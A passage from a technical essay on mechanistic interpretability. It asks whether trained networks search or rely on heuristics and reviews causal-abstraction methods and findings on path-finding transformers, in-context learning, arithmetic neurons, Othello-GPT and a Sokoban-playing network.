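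The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a subspace with no effect on the output (an inert subspace) would achieve the same. On 32 of the 64 inputs, the Y side of the expression determines the output. For example, "op2(X) and false" is false whatever op2(X) is. Swapping op2 or op2(X) into these inputs should never change the output, so an inert subspace passes every swap among them. On the other 32 inputs, op2(X) is true for 16, and an inert subspace also passes every swap among those 16. That makes 48 inputs, or 75%, while one causal model alone would get 32, or 50%. The real subspaces did have some effect, because every model reached an IIA of 0.8 on the full set of inputs and an inert subspace would score about 0.75 for these variables. But the rise from 50% to 75% could come entirely from combining two models. The 88% result (56 inputs) is better evidence, because an inert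 subspace can't reach it with two such models.

Even 88% isn't enough to conclude that the network uses different algorithms on different inputs. Storing op2 and storing op2(X) are successive stages of the same calculation. A model that combines the two describes a network that has got further by layer 10 on some inputs than on others, and Pîslar and colleagues present their causal models as different points in a computation. Similarly, one layer of a path-finding network might store the node one edge above the goal on some inputs and the node two edges above it on others. A switched mixture of causal models would describe that layer best, even though the network ran the same search algorithm on every input.

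### A piecewise model of path-finding

To describe a real switch between search and a heuristic, we would need a model like the following, which is for an imaginary network. Let d be the number of edges from the current node to the goal, and call a node without children a leaf.

- If d ≤ 5: the model computes P1, P2 and so on, climbing from the goal up to C. The output is C.
- If d > 5: D is the set of children of the current node that are not leaves. The output is a member of D.

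This is already more useful than "the network searches on paths of up to five edges", because it also predicts what happens on longer paths. When the correct child's sibling is a leaf, the network will choose correctly at any distance. When both children have children of their own, the heuristic leaves a tie, so the network should make mistakes if the goal is far away. To give a definite prediction for swaps on those inputs, the description also needs a rule for breaking the tie or a probability for each child.

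The condition d ≤ 5 causes a deeper problem, because an investigator can check it easily but the network can hardly find the distance without doing most of the climb. More plausibly, the network starts the climb on every input, runs the heuristic alongside it, and uses the climb's result if the climb reaches the current node in time. Such a network would be a blended mixture, even though it would match the piecewise model on every ordinary input. An investigator could test for this by taking a short path and replacing the climb's variables with their states from a long path, on which the climb never finished. The network should then choose a child that is not a leaf if the heuristic was running all along, but there is no reason to expect this if the network runs only the search on short paths.

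The scoring method of Pîslar and colleagues would miss this, since it only uses swaps within a cell. Suppose path lengths are spread evenly from one to ten. Each cell then contains half the inputs, and the combined model could have a strength of 100% and an IIA of 1. But half of all possible swaps cross the boundary, and the score would include none of them.

### Fitting a blend to the outputs

Blended mixtures have a separate literature, mostly on in-context learning, in which a trained network adapts to its input sequence without any change to its weights. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed collection of Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

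They described four algorithms for this task, which differ in two ways. An algorithm can count how often each state occurs, or how often each transition between states occurs. It can then use the counts to recognise a chain from training and apply that chain's memorised probabilities (retrieval), or estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone (inference). Retrieval works better on chains from training, and inference works better on new ones.

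Their method, linear interpolation of algorithms, finds the weighted average of the four that comes closest to the network's predictions. It chooses weights w(a) that minimise

E[ (p(network) − Σ w(a)·p(a))² ], with every w(a) ≥ 0 and Σ w(a) = 1

Here p(a) is the prediction of algorithm a, and E is the average over many sequences from the training chains. The fits were almost perfect. With 64 training chains, the network first counted single states, then moved to inference from pairs. After about a thousand training steps, retrieval from pairs slowly took over. Retrieval improved predictions on training chains but worsened them on new ones. In another setup, the error on training chains fell smoothly while the weights moved from one algorithm to another, so that error alone would not have revealed the changes.

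Park and colleagues could also use weights fitted only on training chains to predict how well the network would do on new chains, including its sudden improvement and later decline. This is probably the best argument for describing the whole mixture, because the network's error on familiar inputs revealed little about how it would do on unfamiliar ones.

If a blend of the algorithms closely fits the network's outputs, that is also some evidence against switching. Suppose one algorithm gives a particular next state a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. A network that blends them equally always predicts 0.5, while a network that switches between them predicts 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the rest. The best fixed blend would miss each of the switching network's predictions by 0.4. An almost perfect fit therefore makes switching unlikely wherever the algorithms disagree. The blend's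 weights can still vary with some feature of the input, and Park and colleagues report that the mixture changes with how much of the sequence the network has seen.

But the fit cannot show that the network contains four procedures, because a single procedure that computed the averaged prediction directly would give the same outputs. Park and colleagues looked for the separate algorithms in attention patterns (which earlier positions the network draws on) and in single neurons. With four training chains, neuron outputs matched the transition probabilities of the training chains (average divergence 0.09) much better than those of unseen chains (0.17). With 2,048 training chains, where inference dominates, the divergences were 0.17 and 0.18. They call this evidence preliminary and leave causal tests to later work.

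### Mixtures inside the network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, ran such a test on the same task. They traced a sparse circuit for each of the four algorithms. For inference from pairs, the second attention layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. For retrieval, the same layer averages over the whole sequence to form a vector that identifies the chain. When they replaced this vector in a run on chain A with one from a sequence generated by chain B, the network predicted according to chain B. This is good evidence for retrieval as an internal process. However, they ran the swap in networks where retrieval already dominated, so the result doesn't show how the two algorithms interact when both are active.

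The same paper also shows that a network's outputs are weak evidence of its internal mechanism. Gibson and colleagues restricted the second attention layer to plain averaging, which rules out the circuit that looks for earlier occurrences. The same four phases still appeared if the network had enough dimensions, and the averaging circuit had also learned to do inference. Linear interpolation would assign the same label to the restricted and unrestricted networks.

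The algorithms in a mixture may also share parts of the network. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer trained to label handwritten characters after seeing two labelled examples. The network first relied on the pairings of character and label in the examples. Later it relied on pairings memorised in training, provided the right label also appeared in the examples. Both strategies were present for a long stretch of training. They shared the second layer, which copied the chosen label to the output, and the change between strategies happened almost entirely in the first layer. A swap in the second layer of such a network would disturb both strategies. The combined models of Pîslar and colleagues give each algorithm its own variables, but those variables may occupy overlapping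 parts of the network.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a blend with interchange interventions directly. Suppose the base text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about Tim. In the source text, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. After a swap at the last word, each mechanism leads to a different answer:

- The positional mechanism carries "second in the list", so the answer is jam.
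- The lexical mechanism carries "Ann", so the answer is ale.
- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the word "pie", so the answer is pie.

With twenty items, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle of the list. The network's scores had peaks at all three predicted items in the same run, a broad one for position and sharp ones for the other two. We would expect this pattern from a blended mixture but not from a switched one. Near the ends of the list, position dominates almost completely, so an investigator who looked only at the answers could mistake the same network for a switched mixture.

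The causal model adds up the contributions of the three mechanisms, with weights that depend on position in the list. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the network's, on a scale where 1 means identical. A model that used position alone scored 0.44, and one that gave every item the same probability scored 0.50. The sum is an approximation, because the mechanisms also strengthen or suppress each other when the items they point to are close together.

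### The objection that more algorithms always fit better

Adding an algorithm to the mixture never worsens the best possible fit, because the algorithm can always be given a weight of zero or an empty cell. In the extreme case, every input has its own cell, so the only swap possible within a cell is between an input and itself, which always succeeds. Strength and IIA would then both be 100%, but the description would contain no information about how the network works. The inert subspace in the Boolean task shows that the problem already arises with only two causal models.

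As with a single search region, the most direct safeguard is to test on new inputs. Pîslar and colleagues chose and scored their cells on the same inputs. In the Boolean task these were all 64 possible inputs, so none were left for a separate test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had 8,000 average predictions, one for each combination of the three items that the mechanisms could point to. They fitted their model on 70% of these, used 15% to check the fit during development and kept 15% for the final test. The model has about 44 adjustable numbers, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the score of 0.95.

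They also removed one mechanism at a time. When the answer came first in its group of three words, dropping the lexical mechanism reduced the similarity only from 0.95 to 0.94, while dropping the reflexive mechanism reduced it to 0.69. When the answer came last, dropping the lexical mechanism reduced the similarity much more than dropping the reflexive one. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the extra mechanisms only fitted noise. Similarly, Park and colleagues tried two further algorithms but left them out because they contributed little.

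A penalty for complexity is another safeguard. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, used one to predict the weights of a blend instead of fitting them afresh for each network. They considered a predictor that memorises the training tasks and one that generalises to new tasks. The weight of the memorising predictor is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of

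η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs, and a parameter β controls the weight of this estimate. The formula closely predicted the behaviour of networks trained under conditions not used in the fit, with only α, β and γ fitted for each type of task. But their evidence also comes from outputs alone, and the penalty concerns what is easy for the network to learn, not how much freedom the investigator had.

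An investigator can apply the same idea to a partition by counting the bits needed to write it down. If each of 64 inputs is assigned arbitrarily to one of two causal models or the trivial model, recording the assignment can take about 101 bits, while the complete table of correct answers takes only 64. Such a partition would be longer than the behaviour it is supposed to explain, unless a short rule defines the same cells. "The goal is at most five edges away" is a short rule, and its length doesn't grow with the number of trees.

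A reason for the boundary that doesn't depend on the swaps is better still. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have one for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Their language models can only draw on earlier words, so when the answer comes before the word used in the question, the model cannot store that word with the answer for later lookup. The lexical mechanism should therefore matter little when the answer comes first in its group, as they found. In the imaginary path-finding network, depth could explain the boundary. If the network has six layers, climbs one edge per layer and needs the last layer to choose a child, its limit should be five edges. A network trained in the same way with eight layers should then search on paths of up to seven edges.

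## The view that neither description fits

Both views so far assume the right algorithm is among the candidates. The imaginary path-finding network climbed from the goal or avoided dead ends, and the investigator only had to find out which it did on each input. A real network might do neither. If swaps that test for the climb succeed on short paths and fail on long ones, the network could be running a third procedure that resembles the climb only when the path is short.

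This view has two versions, which differ on whether the network searches. In one, what looks like an algorithm is a large collection of local rules, so the network only appears to search. In the other, the network runs an algorithm that isn't in any textbook, and that algorithm may well be a form of search.

### Arithmetic from thousands of small rules

The most detailed evidence for local rules comes from arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B, the model they describe most fully, reads each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it has no separate digits to subtract column by column.

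The researchers first replaced one component's activity at a time with its activity on a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the probabilities of the two answers shifted. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer there. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. Faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5%, in each of the later layers.

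Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron in layer 24 becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder (such as the first number being even), to a pattern of digits or to two equal numbers. A few rules together can give 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, though no single rule does. For example, if one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 140 to 160, and a third raises those ending in 8, then 158 is the only number that all three raise.

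Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. When they silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that the rule covers fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and usually fell less on other prompts. In a second test, they used the numbers in each prompt to work out which rules should apply, then silenced neurons for those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. The second test is more convincing because the rules predicted which neurons each prompt depended on.

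Silencing a neuron is still a weaker test than an interchange intervention, because it shows that the neuron matters but not that its activity has the effect the rule describes. An interchange intervention could test this by giving the 150-to-180 neuron its state from another prompt and checking whether the scores in that range change by the predicted amount.

The bag of heuristics might also have replaced an earlier algorithm. To check, the researchers examined saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from training step 23,000 to step 143,000. The version from step 23,000 was the earliest that was good at arithmetic. The final rules appeared gradually. On average across the versions, the neurons that already had their final rule accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. In each version, silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The network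 therefore seems to have relied on heuristics from the time it became good at arithmetic.

The rules also seem to hold across formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same sums as symbols, word problems and Python code. A compact set of neurons was important in all three formats and mostly followed the same kinds of rule in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of these neurons from the successful run corrected over 97% of the failures for addition and subtraction. The similarity of the rules across formats is better evidence than these corrections that the rules are a lasting part of the network. The neurons are in the layers where the answer first becomes readable, so copying their activity could simply transfer the answer.

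### Othello and the length of a list

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer trained to predict legal moves in random games of Othello. It receives only the list of moves, yet researchers can read the state of each square from its activity. An ordinary program would store the board and update it after every move. A transformer can't do this directly, because information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. If later layers work out the board after one move, the early layers can't use that result to process the next move. Eight layers can therefore make only a few exact updates in sequence, while a game can last 60 moves.

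Researchers who investigated the network in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the board from many independent rules. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes one such rule, which shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule ignores the colours of the pieces on B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires wrongly and later layers have to compensate. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early on. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

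The later post *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, tested a tidier hypothesis. In Othello, a move flips every straight line of opposing pieces between the new piece and another piece of the same colour. The author defined rules that each specify a direction, the number of pieces to flip and the square where the line ends, and found neurons that activated for particular flips. To test whether these neurons were enough, the author switched off every neuron except those relevant to a given flip, and the network no longer flipped the pieces correctly.

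This is mild evidence against a compact algorithm, because the family of flipping rules was a good candidate for one. But the classification may have missed some neurons, or the flips may depend on neurons that also have other functions. The result is also a problem for the view that a tidy list of separate rules is the whole explanation.

A long list of rules can still implement an algorithm. The 2024 study also examined how the network recognises legal moves. A move is legal if it starts a line of opposing pieces that ends in one of the player's own, and 1,036 such patterns fit on the board. Single neurons in three of the layers identified 75% of them almost perfectly. Although the patterns look like separate rules, the definition of a legal move generates all of them by varying the square, the direction and the length of the line. A network that checks every pattern at once is therefore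 carrying out that definition in parallel.

Computer hardware adds numbers in much the same way. Its circuit consists of many simple gates, and the algorithm is visible only in the short instructions for wiring them together. So a list of rules is a bag of heuristics only if a much shorter description can't generate it. The A4 rule is a better example of a heuristic, because it is sometimes wrong.

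By this standard, the arithmetic result is less settled than it appears. Naganna and colleagues list rival explanations, including one in which a language model computes the rough size of the answer along one pathway and its finer details along another. Rules about ranges and remainders could be the small parts of such a scheme. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of rule by what people can recognise.

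### Heuristic and exact models of quantity comparison

One way to decide between heuristics and an exact method is to write both down as causal models and run the same kind of swap for each. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, did this with questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?". Write r for a numeral and s for the size of its unit in metres. The correct answer depends on the sign of

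margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m the margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger, although 110 cm has the larger numeral but the smaller unit. The language model Qwen3-4B-Base was 100% accurate when one quantity was ten to a hundred times the other, but 75% to 79% accurate when it was less than about 1.6 times the other.

The researchers then tried to predict how strongly the model preferred each answer. On pairs within that factor of 1.6, two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation in its preferences, while the exact margin explained 2%. When they allowed a curved relationship, the exact margin predicted best over all the examples but still predicted poorly on close pairs.

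The causal test used distributed alignment search, the method that learns which subspace to swap. Half the swaps should have changed the answer, so chance was 0.5. The table gives the average interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over three layers when every causal model was tested on the same base inputs and target answers.

| Variables in the causal model | IIA |
|---|---|
| Difference between the numerals, difference between the units | 0.891 |
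| Size of each quantity on a common scale | 0.808 |
| Difference between the numerals, each unit separately | 0.805 |
| Each numeral and each unit separately | 0.777 |

Swapping with random subspaces and exchanging the two learned subspaces both gave scores close to 0.5, so the first score depends on having the right alignment.

The swaps support the view that the network compares numerals with numerals and units with units. They do not show that it uses heuristics to do so, although Sasaki and colleagues read the result as support for heuristics. In their first causal model, the output depends on whether the two differences add up to more than zero. That sum is the margin, so this model gives the right answer on every input, just like the model that converts both quantities to a common scale. The swaps therefore compare two exact methods that group the same four numbers differently. The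 evidence that the network's comparisons are crude comes from the predictions of its preferences.

A direct test would use a causal model whose variables hold only the crude cues, and swaps for which the crude and exact models predict different answers. Sasaki and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out exact computation, and that it may coexist with heuristics in the same model. They also looked at a few written solutions by a related model trained to reason in text. That model often converted the units correctly, but it could decide an easy comparison by stating that one length was far larger.

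### Shortest paths from distances between edges

In the second version of the view, the network has an algorithm that nobody thought to test for. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in connected graphs of up to ten nodes. The input lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the target. The network was 99.42% accurate on about 500,000 test problems, which used graphs that were not in the training set.

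In the network Cohen and colleagues studied, the first layer seems to give every edge a position in space, with edges that are close in the graph placed close together. In the second layer, some attention heads focus on the edges at the current node and others on the edges at the target. They found no evidence of a textbook method, which would work outwards from a node and build up distances edge by edge.

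The positions resemble a construction from spectral graph theory. First, we build the line graph, which has one node for each edge of the original graph, and connect two of these nodes if their edges share an endpoint. Let A be the matrix that records these connections and D the diagonal matrix of how many connections each node has. Then we compute the eigenvectors of

L = I − D^(−1/2) · A · D^(−1/2)

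Each eigenvector assigns one number to every edge. For eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues, these numbers change gradually across the graph, so they can serve as coordinates. The researchers' algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation, uses these coordinates at each step to measure the distance from every edge at the current node to every edge at the target, then moves along the edge that comes closest.

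In the small tree used earlier, where node 1 leads to nodes 2 and 3 and node 3 leads to nodes 4 and 5, the first coordinate is as follows.

| Edge | Coordinate |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.73 |
| 1–3 | 0.29 |
| 3–4 | −0.44 |
| 3–5 | −0.44 |

To get from node 1 to node 5, the algorithm compares the two edges at node 1 with edge 3–5. Edge 1–3 is 0.73 away and edge 1–2 is 1.17 away, so the algorithm moves to node 3. At node 3, the first coordinate can't distinguish edge 3–4 from edge 3–5, so the algorithm needs a second coordinate. Cohen and colleagues found that one coordinate was enough for roughly 80% of their graphs.

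Two results connect this algorithm to the network. Distances between the network's edge positions correlated at 0.92 with the spectral distances. The algorithm also implies that a network needs at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges. A graph with ten nodes can have up to 45 edges, and a network with 32 dimensions failed to learn the task while one with 64 succeeded. The 32-dimensional network learned when the graphs had at most 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. A small network could fail for other reasons, but few of those reasons would put the limit between 25 and 35 edges.

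The algorithm's 99.32% accuracy is much weaker evidence than it looks, because any exact method would score 100% and so would differ from the network on only 0.58% of the problems. The researchers also raised the number of coordinates for graphs that needed it, and if that means raising it until the algorithm succeeded, the score overstates the algorithm's accuracy. Checking whether the network fails on the same graphs as the algorithm would be more informative. Cohen and colleagues also report no interchange interventions. The obvious one is simple and would give an edge at the current node the position of an edge near the target, to see whether the network moves along it.

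Even if the explanation is right, it may not cover every input. On paths of fewer than four nodes, the attention heads were less focused, and the researchers suggest that the network may look up the answer when an edge connects the start and the target. During training, it learned these one-edge paths first, then improved on all longer paths together. If the network does use a lookup for one-edge paths, it is a switched mixture of that lookup and an unfamiliar algorithm.

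The unfamiliar part is debatable as an example of search. The algorithm compares the possible next edges, but it doesn't follow any of them to see where they lead, and it never goes back. All its information about the rest of the graph is in the coordinates. Using them is closer to reading a direction off a map than to exploring routes. The algorithm isn't much like a heuristic based on surface features either, since the coordinates depend on the whole graph.

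### Planning from both ends in Sokoban

A network that plays Sokoban is a better example of search in an unfamiliar form. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps its internal state between moves. It learned by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure.

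In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read the direction in which a box would leave each square. The probes predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. In 82.5% of cases, editing the network's activity to change the predicted direction could redirect a box in at least one of the other three directions. The plan also improved with time. Six extra rounds of computation before the first move raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, and its plan grew faster than usual while it did so.

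They nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and no correlation between the extra computation a level needed and the number of positions that A*, the standard planning algorithm, examined.

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board, and found that 59 of them store the plan. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these path channels had stored from earlier moves, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly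 chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The weights between the channels show how the network builds a plan:

1. It marks possible first moves next to the boxes and possible last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Straight extensions have larger weights than turns, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
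3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path that runs into an obstacle and weaken it, which allows an alternative to take over.
4. Where paths compete for the same square, the strongest direction suppresses the others.

The researchers tested several of these steps separately. In one level, the backward path from the target went straight through a junction, then turned and ran into a wall. Negative numbers then spread back to the junction, and the network found the correct route. When the researchers forced the number at the wall to be positive, the network kept a path that went through the wall. In another level, which had two equally good routes, they removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both plans stayed active.

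The account also worked on unfamiliar inputs. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, and very long paths faded before they were complete. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40×40 level. Because the account identified which weights to change, and by how much, for a board with sixteen times the area, it is unlikely to depend on peculiarities of the training levels.

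This is search in the ordinary sense. The network extends possible sequences of moves, drops those that fail and chooses among the rest. The researchers also call it a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that is itself an optimizer. The path strengths resemble an internal measure of value, but they leave out the small penalty that training imposed for each step. The network usually takes shorter routes only because they connect first. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network is an optimizer only if these strengths amount to an objective represented inside it, but it can be a searcher even if they don't.

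### Reasons to reject a list of rules

"Neither" is harder to defend than it sounds, because a list of rules is itself a causal model. For arithmetic, it can be written as

score(r) = Σ a(i)·v(i, r)

Here a(i) is how strongly rule i responds to the input, v(i, r) is how much rule i favours the answer r, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. An investigator can treat each a(i) as a variable, align it with a neuron and swap its value. If the swaps succeed, the network is a blended mixture with thousands of components. An investigator who says that no causal model describes the network needs a reason to reject this one.

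Length is one possible reason, as it was for arbitrary partitions of the inputs. The list for addition has about 3,200 neurons. It is far shorter than a table of the behaviour it explains, which has about 500,000 entries for all the sums up to 1,000, but far longer than the instructions for column addition.

A list of heuristics can also fail to predict what the network does on new inputs, including its mistakes. The arithmetic rules predict mistakes poorly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong, and found that more rules applied, on average, to the prompts it got wrong. The rules' total contribution to the correct answer was only slightly lower on those prompts. The two cues in quantity comparison do better. They predict that errors will be concentrated where the numerals and units point to opposite answers with similar strength,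 and Sasaki and colleagues found them concentrated there.

The last reason is that the variables may not be stable. A rule is useful in a causal model only if the same part of the network implements it on different inputs and its effect doesn't depend on everything else. The shared arithmetic neurons suggest some stability across formats. In the failed experiment from *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, neurons that seemed to represent flips could not produce them alone, which suggests less stability in Othello-GPT.

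None of these reasons has a natural cut-off, so an investigator should state limits in advance, such as the longest acceptable list and the lowest acceptable IIA on new inputs. Without such limits, a verdict of "neither" may only mean that nobody has found a good description yet.

### Failing to match one search algorithm

The Sokoban work also shows that a network that searches can easily fail a test for search. A* examines one position at a time, so it takes longer on a level with many side routes that look promising. The network extends all its paths at once, so if each end of a path grows by one square per round, a route of 20 squares connects in about ten rounds, however many side routes there are. The lack of correlation with A* was therefore weak evidence against other kinds of search.

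The same mistake could happen with interchange interventions, and the result would look just like partial search. Suppose a path-finding network climbs from the goal to P1 and P2, the nodes one and two edges above it. At the same time, it works down three edges from the current node and labels each node it reaches with the current node's child that leads there. If P2 has a label, that label is the answer.

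On paths of up to four edges, this network computes every node that the climb from the goal predicts, because the only node above P2 and below the current node is the answer itself. On a path of five edges, the climb also predicts a variable P3, which the network never computes. The network runs the same search, from both ends, on all of these paths. But swaps for P3 would fail, so an investigator who tested only the climb might report that the network searches on paths of up to four edges and uses something else on longer ones. Investigators should therefore test causal models that search forwards and from both ends, as well as the climb, before attributing failed swaps to a heuristic.

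## Can the inputs on which a network searches be stated in advance? Evidence from trees and graphs

The number of layers in a transformer could explain where its search stops. If each layer extends the search by a known distance, an investigator can calculate, before running any swaps, the longest path the network can search. Several groups have trained transformers to find paths in trees and graphs, and their results show when this calculation works.

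### A climb of one edge per layer

The best example is the path-finding transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues. They generated random 16-node trees, in which no node has more than two children, and chose a leaf as the goal. The network reads the edges of the tree, then the goal and the root, and must write out the path from the root to the goal. It has six layers with one attention head each. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It could not feasibly have memorised the answers, since by the researchers' formula there are about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size.

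The network finds each next node in a single pass through its layers:

1. The first layer copies the parent in each edge to the position of the child, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network produces its answer.
2. The second layer looks for the edge that ends at the goal and copies the parent in that edge to the last position.
3. Each later layer does the same, starting from the node that the previous layer found.

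Layer ℓ therefore writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. With L layers, the climb covers at most L − 1 edges, which is five for this network. The limit applies to each prediction separately, so on a path of ten edges, the goal is too far away for the first five choices but close enough for the last five.

### Swaps that should change nothing

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with causal scrubbing, a method introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Like an interchange intervention, it puts activity from one run of the network into another, but only when, under the hypothesis, the swapped part should have the same value for both inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should do as well as before. Geiger and colleagues (2025) include causal scrubbing among the methods that the theory of causal abstraction can describe.

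For example, suppose the goal is node 5 and its parent is node 3. The second layer should then write "3" at the last position. To test this, the investigator finds another tree in which node 3 is also the goal's parent but everything else may differ, and copies the second layer's output from that tree into the original run. The network should still choose the right next node if the output carries only the goal's parent, but performance should fall if it carries anything else the network needs.

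The score compares losses. A network's loss is low when it gives a high probability to the right answer. Write L(model) for the loss of the trained network, L(scrubbed) for its loss after the swaps, and L(random) for the loss of a model that gives every possible output the same probability. Then

recovered loss = (L(scrubbed) − L(random)) / (L(model) − L(random))

The score is 1 if the swaps do no harm and 0 if they leave the network no better than a uniform guess. It is negative if they make the network confidently wrong.

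For paths of up to five edges, Brinkmann and colleagues recovered close to 100% of the performance. Lower scores would have been hard to interpret because the baseline, a uniform guess among the network's 35 possible symbols, is so weak. Its loss is ln 35, or about 3.56. Suppose the trained network has a loss of 0.01, and the swaps destroy everything except its information about which two nodes are the current node's children. It would then choose between them at random, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula would give a score of 81% even though the network had lost all information about the goal. One of the researchers behind causal scrubbing later commented that they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret its numbers.

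Even a score near 100% leaves some doubt about the climb, because none of these swaps is expected to change the answer, so a head with no effect on the answer would pass. The missing test is to swap in the second layer's output from a tree where the goal has a different parent. If that parent lies under the current node's other child, the network should continue the climb from that parent and choose the other child.

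Redwood Research also warns that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together. On a path of exactly five edges, the node five edges above the goal is the current node, which the network can read directly from its input. The node four edges above the goal is the answer. Swaps that preserve these nodes can't show that the network found them by climbing. Better evidence of climbing comes from layers 2 to 4, which write nodes that are neither the current node nor the answer.

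Brinkmann and colleagues also scrubbed the heads separately, whereas the original method makes every swap the hypothesis allows at once. This matters because errors can add up. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small network that checks whether brackets match. Testing two different pairs of claims recovered 88% and 84% of the network's performance, but testing all three together recovered 72%.

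### The boundary inside the network

On paths longer than five edges, the heads in the network's first four layers still mostly behaved in a way consistent with the climb. Only those in the last two layers behaved very differently, and scrubbing them made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. The table summarises what each part of the network does.

| Layers | Goal at most five edges away | Goal further away |
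|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts each edge together and copies the goal | The same |
| 2–4 | Climb from the goal | The same |
| 5–6 | Continue the climb if necessary | Join separately computed paths and favour children that are not leaves |

Whether the description holds therefore depends on the layer as well as the input. The statement "layer 2 writes the parent of the goal" is true for nearly all inputs, while "layer 6 writes the node five edges above the goal" is true only for some. A single coverage figure for the whole climb would hide this difference, so it is better to report coverage separately for each variable. Here, coverage would be high for the first three nodes above the goal and lower for the next two.

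This pattern fits the earlier argument that a network can't determine the distance to the goal before it climbs. Only the late layers need to behave differently when the climb falls short.

#### Several climbs at once

On long paths, the late layers still do a form of search, among other things. While the last position climbs from the goal, other positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, climb from other nodes. The network can use these positions as working memory because they hold symbols such as commas, or information that it has already copied elsewhere. If the last position has climbed from G to C to B, and a register token has climbed from B to E to A, the network can join the two paths, so the last position gets from G to A without climbing the last two edges itself.

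The researchers tested this by replacing the activity at the register tokens after layer 4 with activity from another tree. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost none at five edges and a large effect on longer paths. This is good evidence for the boundary, since another experiment on a different part of the network found a change in behaviour at the same distance. The first experiment lacked a swap like this one, which changed the network's preferences when the explanation predicted that it would.

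So five edges is the limit of the climb from the goal, but not of search, whose limit is harder to state. Each register token usually starts from the same node across trees. The one at position 36 mostly starts from node 6, unless node 6 is a leaf or appears later in the input. Whether node 6 lies in a useful place on the path depends on how the tree is numbered, so the network might search successfully on one tree and fail on another of the same shape. An investigator could write down which trees have a suitable starting node, but the rule would be long and would depend on details unrelated to the problem's difficulty.

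#### Favouring children that are not leaves

The other late mechanism is a heuristic. The heads in the last two layers use every edge except those that leave the current node. Each edge raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. In the small tree used earlier, with node 1 as the current node, the heads use the edges 3–4 and 3–5. This raises node 3's score twice, lowers the scores of nodes 4 and 5, and leaves node 2's unchanged, so node 3 scores highest whatever the goal is.

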